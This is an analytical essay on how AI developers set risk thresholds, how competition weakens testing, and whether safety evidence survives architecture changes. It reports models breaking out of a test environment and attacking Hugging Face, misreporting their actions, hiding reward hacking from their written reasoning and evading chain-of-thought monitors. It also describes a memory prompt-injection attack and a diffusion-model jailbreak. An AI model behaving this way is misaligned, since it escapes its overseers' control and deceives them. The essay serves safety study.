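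This approach works only if the safeguards work. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A developer that relies on safeguards because it can't rule out a dangerous ability has to test them as hard as it tested the model.

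Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might pose a High risk. High is the lower of two thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. For hacking, a model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

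On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from test results and expert opinion. It introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also promised more testing before any release. A strict reader of the framework could object that OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra until someone had shown that the new controls were good enough for a Critical model, though OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet shown that Astra was one.

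Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. By then the company was also dealing with the incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring a model used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

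The new monitoring system puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue an activity that triggers an alarm. When the alarm concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms. It would need much more evidence to justify cancelling a product.

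Even so, another research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

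The tests had found a fault in GPT-6.1, so the decision about it didn't depend on the burden of proof. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is also much easier than showing that either one is safe. The comparison kept a worse model off the market but left in use GPT-6 Astra, which had tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises.

Rules about release also miss harm from models used inside the company. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that developers' internal models may not have had much safety testing and sometimes run without safeguards. Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Chan also thought the evaluations developers publish before a release may not reflect how they have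 used the model themselves. OpenAI's later guidelines extend the precautionary rule to this earlier stage by calling for safety documents before a training run continues.

### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

Anthropic faced a harder case in 2026, with its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company's policy sets the threshold at twice the pace of research before AI assistance. Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer helped, because its models had reached the top of the scale. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace.

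*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

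METR then made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

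Under a permissive rule, nobody has shown that Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the estimate of 1.9 is below two. Under a precautionary rule, Anthropic has to treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval lies below two, and the interval extends to 2.8. More data might narrow the interval, but if the true figure is close to two, the interval could include two for a long time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

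On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense because a company can measure a faster pace only after several months of it, and its models may advance a long way in that time. But outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast about itself, and this one didn't settle whether METR was right that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

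### What a test is worth to the firm that pays for it

Suppose a developer's usual tests have found nothing, but there is still a 2 per cent chance that its new model is seriously dangerous. Further testing would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the danger if there is one, and would delay the release at a cost of $500 million. If the developer released a dangerous model, it would lose $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business. Society as a whole would lose $200 billion.

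The test has a 1 per cent chance (2 per cent times 50 per cent) of preventing the loss, so its expected value is 1 per cent of the loss the decision-maker would bear.

| Who bears the loss | Size of the loss | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| Society | $200 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $500 million |

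The developer would lose money by testing, even if the test were certain to find the danger. Society would gain from any test with a detection probability above 12.5 per cent. It would gain from three such tests in a row if they were independent. The third would be worth about $508 million, because a 0.5 per cent chance of danger would remain after two clean results. The fourth would be worth about half as much.

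The developer in this example isn't careless or dishonest. It may know the 2 per cent figure and still decide against testing, because it would bear only a tenth of the loss. If the law made it liable for at least $50 billion, this test would pay for itself. However, a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability has less effect on the very largest harms.

Competition increases the cost of testing. Suppose that $400 million of the $500 million is profit from customers who would go to a rival during the delay. If every developer delayed its release by the same amount, the developer would keep those customers, the delay would cost it only $100 million, and the test would be worth running because its value is $200 million. Each developer might therefore be willing to test only if the others did too. The delay also costs society less than it costs the developer, since customers who switch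 to a rival still get a model. But the test has little social value if they switch to a model that nobody has tested properly.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the best-known formal account of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Taking more care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

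Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its expected score from winning is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the score it loses when its rival wins. It will cut safety to overtake the leader if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which happens when s is above Δ/e. So the leader chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the other team won't overtake it, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

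| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The closer the rivals are, the fewer safety precautions the leader can take and still win. More teams also make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If there are two teams and both know each other's capability and their own, the chance averages 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that knowledge could increase the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is slightly behind.

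These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single prize, while a real developer that loses one product launch can win the next. It also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but some of it makes products better. For example, a chatbot that stays within its instructions is easier to sell. Still, the link between a small lead and low safety doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, note that companies in race models typically sacrifice safety under a wide range of assumptions.

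Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose how dangerous its AI will be. In practice a developer has to find out, and Bova and colleagues model that search. They place dangers on a single scale of severity. At each level y, the tests have a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that level. The developer's estimate of the danger is the most severe level that any test detects, so it is always a lower bound. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate falls below a threshold T is

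exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral taken from T to Y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−k(Y − T)). This chance is zero when the system only just reaches the threshold and rises to 95 per cent when the system is 3/k beyond it. (The 3 is approximately −ln 0.05, as in the rule of three.) If k is 2, the system has to be 1.5 units past the threshold for the developer to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If competition halves spending on tests and k falls to 1, that distance doubles to 3 units.

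Bova and colleagues describe how competition can cause developers to miss dangers, either by preventing them from building good tests or by stopping them from acting on the results. To limit the delay in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold, they recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate of models' abilities and tests for more severe dangers. The second kind is harder to justify to a company in a hurry, because the current model will probably lack the abilities those tests measure.

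### Less time and weaker promises

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

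A simple calculation shows how much that reply could matter. Suppose that finding a danger takes 60 days on average, with an equal chance each day. Six months of testing would find it about 95 per cent of the time, and one week would find it 11 per cent of the time. If automation made each day of testing as effective as ten days were before, one week would find it 69 per cent of the time. The report is therefore good evidence that competition shortened the tests, but only weak evidence of how many dangers the shorter tests missed. Automated tests would probably help most with dangers that someone has already described.

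Competition has also influenced developers' written policies. The "Marginal risk" section of the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

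A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. If a rival was about to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz notes that in its August 2026 risk report, the company considered both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist.

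The argument for such clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a developer prevents very little by blocking them in its own. The argument is much weaker for misaligned models, because each one is a separate source of danger, and a rival's badly behaved agent doesn't make the developer's own agent any less likely to attack someone.

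OpenAI's conditions also limit how far standards can fall. If two developers each promise to stay stricter than the other, they can't keep lowering their safeguards in turn. But either can follow a third developer that has made no such promise, so the least careful company can lower everyone's standards. To keep its promise, a developer must also know how good that company's safeguards are, and rivals have reasons not to share this information.

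### Withholding evidence from rivals

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition can keep evidence from the public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

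Anthropic's reason for withholding the data is partly commercial, but it may also be a good safety reason. If the data show how to make AI research faster, publishing them could speed up every developer, including careless ones. Armstrong and colleagues' result also suggests that rivals may take more chances if they learn they are close behind. However, largely the same data show both Anthropic's competitive position and how near it is to a dangerous threshold. Readers can't check METR's conclusion and can only decide how far to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for the work but accepted free use of its models.

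The redactions also affect what people can conclude about the future. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Because this is a negative finding, its reliability depends on how thorough the search was, and the public can't check that. Mowshowitz would have accepted the redactions if the alternative were no report at all, but he also wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Giving the evidence to a body that doesn't compete with Anthropic would be a sensible compromise, and METR's access shows that a company will sometimes agree to it.

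### Limits that rivals might share

Some developers have been more cautious than the race models would predict. OpenAI paused training twice in two months and shelved a finished model while its rivals were close behind. Those decisions had commercial downsides. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. GPT-6.1 had been due out soon after OpenAI's annual developer conference.

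OpenAI's example is encouraging but limited. Most of its pauses came after an incident or a failed test, when it could easily imagine its own losses from another failure. In the worked example, a developer that raised its estimate of the danger from 2 to 6 per cent would find the test worth $600 million and run it out of self-interest. Only the restrictions of 7 August rested mainly on an ability that OpenAI couldn't rule out, and they let some work on Astra continue. The delay to the product was also short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jackson gives the company credit for the decision about GPT-6.1 but thinks that no private company should make it, because the next one may choose differently. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

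In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Each found faults in the other's models, including a tendency to flatter users. A competitor has the skill and motive to search hard for faults, so if it finds none, that can be stronger evidence of safety than the developer finding none. But these models had already been released, so the tests came too late to inform that decision, and two companies that expect to test each other again may search less hard.

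In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make a more ambitious proposal, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. This would apply the precautionary rule to a whole industry. If every developer stopped at the same limit, none would lose customers by stopping, and the cost of extra testing would fall as it does in the worked example.

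Such limits need a measure of ability that companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, taken before any reinforcement learning. If a model typically gives the actual next word piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

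Within days, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and offered to work on shared measures. So one company's disclosure led a rival to disclose too, only a month after Anthropic had redacted METR's evidence for competitive reasons. But Kaplan argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for limits, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

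Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models with published weights, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

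A perplexity figure has the same weakness as a capability test. A low figure proves that a model predicts text well, but a high one doesn't prove that the model is weak, because a developer could train it to do slightly worse on the test texts. A developer that secretly passed the limit would also gain the customers its rivals had given up by stopping. The agreement would therefore need someone to check both the figures and how each company produced them.

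## Checking whether an assessment survives a change of architecture

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The fault was in software that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Two identical units, one of them a backup, tracked the rocket's movements. Both ran a program that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a lower maximum value. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that maximum and the conversion failed. Both units then shut down, as their specification required after any error.

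The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) shows that engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven variables at risk and protected four, but left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed their values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it helped crews restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989.

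The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, which would have exposed the mismatch. An assessor of an AI system can similarly list what each piece of evidence assumes about the design, mark the assumptions that a planned change would break, and redo the work that depends on them. Many of these assumptions concern the model's architecture, meaning how it computes, what information it retains and whether it writes out its reasoning.

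### What each piece of evidence assumes

Suppose the supplier replaces the model inside the office assistant with one of a new architecture, but keeps the program that controls access to the files.

| Evidence | What it assumes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test statistics | The version in use fails as often as the tested version | Only the method: the supplier can send the same requests again |
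| Elicitation results | Testers know the best ways to bring out this model's abilities | Only the method, and testers must also look for new ways |
| Reading the chain of thought | The model has to write out difficult reasoning | Neither, if the reasoning moves inside the model; otherwise the method, after new measurements |
| Findings from interpretability tools | The model's signals have the form the tool expects | Often the method, once someone has refitted the tool, but not the findings |
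| Formal certificate for a network | The network has exactly these weights and operations | Only the method, if the verification tool can handle the new operations |
| Proof about the access program | The model can reach the files only through this program | The result, if that is still true |
| Record of earlier models | The new model resembles them in the ways that matter | The result, but only as far as the resemblance goes |

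The proof about the access program still holds after a change of architecture because the model doesn't appear in it. In the firm's safety case for the merger papers, the sub-claims about the access program and the folder permissions would therefore still hold. The supplier would have to redo the work behind the other three sub-claims, which concern misdirected papers, attacks by outsiders and whether the assistant behaves in use as it did in tests. A safety case that relies more on barriers outside the model takes less work to update.

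### Reasoning that leaves no text

Several developers monitor their models by reading the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why this can work. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves up through a stack of layers. Information can get from an upper layer back to a lower one only if the model writes a word piece and then reads it. The number of layers therefore limits how many reasoning steps, each depending on the last, a model can take before it has to write something down. A model with 100 layers that can do one step per layer must write at least nine word pieces to complete a task with 1,000 such steps.

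A transformer must use its text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and by default people can read that text. Korbak and colleagues don't treat this as a guarantee that monitoring will catch harmful behavior, because a model might write out only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some serious harms may take little reasoning. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to. Monitors can use this too, but training could remove the tendency.

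Coconut, a method from 2024, lets a model reason for several steps without writing. An ordinary model turns its final internal state into a probability for each word piece, picks one and reads it back in. Coconut feeds back the state itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the rule as

e_(t+1) = g(h_t),

where h_t is the internal state after step t, e_(t+1) is the next input, and g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps the model goes back to writing text. During training, such states gradually replace the written steps. A word piece from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most about 16 bits of information, and anyone can read it. The internal state of the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers that nobody can read directly.

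Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, pass each word piece through the same layers several times. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, for an effective depth of 192. It still writes out its reasoning, but it can do more computation between one word piece and the next.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra loops make the written reasoning less informative. They gave models the right answer to a question, presented as a user's guess, and told them to hide that they had used it. Another model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the guess. The score adjusts for questions the models would have got right without the guess. If the guess raises the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, it accounts for at least half of the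 successes, so a monitor that flags 30 per cent of the successes scores 60 per cent (30 divided by 50).

When Wang and colleagues doubled the loops in a smaller Ouro model from four to eight, its score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic puzzles, from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions and from 54.4 to 43.6 per cent on engineering questions. It changed little on the other five tasks. In one logic puzzle, the reasoning referred to the guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, although the model gave the same answer. The reasoning hadn't become shorter overall, and the model's success rate on the logic puzzles fell only from 54 to 49 per cent. A supplier that repeated only its ability tests after such a change would have missed the problem.

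These models are small. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's normal setting, so the result may partly reflect running a model in a way its makers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops through its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to hide the guess, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 79 per cent on average, and the others scored between 66 and 79 per cent. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in their training, but it gives no reason to reject a model just because it loops. The supplier would have to measure the particular model at the number of loops it plans to use.

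### GPT-6 Astra and unwritten reasoning

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. One expert told Fortune this was "potentially reckless". He said that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

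OpenAI's own tests gave this concern some support. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the findings came largely from tests where the company told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

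But Astra can apparently do quite long tasks without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that the model then succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the benchmark has too few long tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had earlier considered what models might do with three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning. It called its measurements a lower bound because better prompting might raise them.

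Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the fall in monitorability comes from the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model card, argues that greater ability alone doesn't explain it, but also that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrence. An assessor of Astra has to redo the work whatever the cause, but the cause matters more for the next model. If greater ability is partly responsible, written reasoning may become less informative even in models with an unchanged architecture, and a rule that requires new tests only when the architecture changes would trigger them too late.

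*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would require a developer to keep its model's written reasoning monitorable and to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing anything. Suppose that planning a certain kind of sabotage takes a skilled person 20 minutes of thought. A model that can do only three minutes' worth of thinking without writing would probably reveal part of its plan. If it could do 30 minutes' worth, it might reveal nothing, so the developer could no longer treat a clean chain of thought as good evidence that there was no plan.

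Monitors could instead read the model's internal states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes earlier work by Ramjee on a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal signals, detected the misaligned reasoning even when the model's output looked harmless. This is encouraging for known kinds of misbehaviour, but developers would find it harder to train a probe for a kind they had never seen. A person reading text can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

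### Google's training accident

A change in training can also make written reasoning less useful as evidence, even if the architecture stays the same. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model learned to talk about reward hacks less but did not learn to use fewer of them.

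*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and the number rose in line with the signs of hacking. The model would have mentioned 89 of those hacks in its reasoning. By the end there would be 126 hacks, and it would have mentioned 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning would conclude that hacking had fallen by 10 per cent when it had risen by 26 per cent. A monitor that only searched for hacking terms would show a much larger fall.

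This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Google could measure the effect because it could recognise likely hacks from the solutions. The effect would be much harder to measure for a hidden intention that hadn't yet affected the model's answers.

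After each training change, developers can run checks that need fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A fall in either would be a good reason to stop relying on the text. But a high score is weaker evidence, since a model that used the user's guess without saying so could still write a clear and complete derivation of the same answer.

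### Designs other than the transformer

In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that the most worrying possibility was probably a move from transformers to architectures that do sophisticated reasoning internally. Some alternatives to the transformer don't do this, however. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, each layer keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it with every word piece:

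h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t.

Here x_t is the new input, A_t controls how much of the old summary to keep, and B_t controls how much of the input to add. The model computes both A_t and B_t from the input. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that models of this kind have much the same limit as transformers on long chains of dependent steps, so these models too would have to write out sufficiently hard reasoning.

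Mamba's main weakness for the office assistant may be its memory. A transformer can look back at any earlier word piece still in view, but Mamba has only its summary, which stays the same size however long the text becomes. If an employee says at the start of a long session that a document is confidential, the summary may no longer contain that warning when she asks for a draft email. The supplier's old tests might consist mostly of short requests, so the supplier should add long ones.

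Interpretability tools have transferred to recurrent models better than one might expect. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three techniques on two such models, Mamba and RWKV, and most of them worked. They steered the models by adding a pattern to their internal signals, read the models' developing predictions at intermediate layers, and looked for correct answers inside models trained to give false ones.

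The details can still differ. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba with a transformer and found many similar internal features and a similar mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence. But Mamba stored the information about a word piece at the position of the next one. An auditor who reused a tool without adjusting for this could look in the wrong place and wrongly conclude that nothing was there. Planting a known behaviour in the new model would show whether the tool still works. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

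The evidence on safety training is less reassuring. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often many at a time and not necessarily from left to right. In *The Devil behind the Mask*, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked such models with prompts that stated the harmful request openly and included part of a harmful answer, with gaps for the model to fill. Against one model, the attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time by one measure, which counts any answer without standard words of refusal as a success.

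A red team used to ordinary chatbots might never try this, because a chatbot writes its answer from the beginning and can refuse in the first few words. A red team that had a 90 per cent chance of finding a way past the old model's safeguards might have a much lower chance with the new one until it learned how that model could fail. The order of writing also affects monitoring. A diffusion model could finalise its answer before filling in the reasoning, so an assessor would need to record the order in which the words appeared.

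### Models that learn or remember after release

Test results apply to the version the supplier tested. If the assistant keeps learning from the firm's documents, its weights change and it becomes a slightly different model. Even a little training can matter a great deal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, also reports some loss of safety after training on ordinary, harmless data.

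Suppose the assistant's weights change every week, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a new way to leak. Over a year, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one update does so. To maintain an upper bound of one leak in 10,000 requests, the supplier would have to run 30,000 clean tests after every update, or nearly 1.6 million a year. Automated tests might make this affordable, but two weeks of red-teaming won't fit between weekly updates. It would be more practical to update the weights a few times a year and assess each version properly.

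An assistant can also remember things by saving notes and reading them later, without changing its weights. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions on a malicious web page could get into ChatGPT's long-term memory and make the app send later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw that let the data out. A test that starts every request with an empty memory would miss this kind of attack, because the harmful instruction arrives in one conversation and the leak happens in another.

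The supplier could test with copies of realistic memories, but requests that share a memory aren't independent. Suppose it runs 75 requests with each of 400 employees' memories, for 30,000 in total. If the correlation between results from the same memory is 0.1, these amount to about 3,600 independent tests. If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 8 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The firm also needs to know whether an assessment covered memory, which DeepMind's safety case left unclear.

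### More computation around the same weights

A developer or a user can make a model more capable without changing its weights or memory by using more computation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average. Someone who can recognise a success and makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. When no one can check the answers, taking a majority vote can help. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

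METR raised this point when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks. It thought the model could plausibly do many hour-long software tasks reliably if expensive software around it combined up to 1,000 samples. METR didn't consider this a serious sabotage risk, partly because of the cost and partly because such tasks were probably still far too easy to matter. The cost argument weakens as computation gets cheaper, so anyone who claims that a model can't do something should state how many attempts, which tools and how much spending the claim allows for.

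Looped models complicate this because an operator can sometimes change the number of loops without retraining. In the Ouro experiment, changing the number barely affected success on the logic puzzles but made the reasoning much less informative. An assessor would therefore have to specify the number of loops as a condition of the assessment, just as Ariane 5's engineers should have specified the range of speeds.

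### What a clean record says about the next model

Developers often support a claim about a new model by pointing out that earlier ones caused no catastrophe. The rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, shows how much this is worth at best. An ignorant observer starts by treating every fault rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n models without the fault, she weights each p by (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the next model has the fault is the weighted average:

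∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals taken from 0 to 1.

Starting from a uniform prior, after 20 models without the fault, the probability that the next model has it is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. That is far too high for a catastrophic fault, though someone with good independent reasons to expect safe models could start from a more favourable prior.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 models are a fair guide to the next one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new architecture makes the old record irrelevant, and that the rule then starts again from a 50 per cent chance of a fault. The overall chance is

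0.8 × 1/22 + 0.2 × 1/2,

or about 14 per cent. A perfect record of 1,000 models would lower it only to about 10 per cent, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the record applies. Starting again from 50 per cent may be too pessimistic. With 10 per cent instead, the overall chance after 20 models would be about 5.6 per cent, but more than a third of that would still come from doubt about the new architecture.

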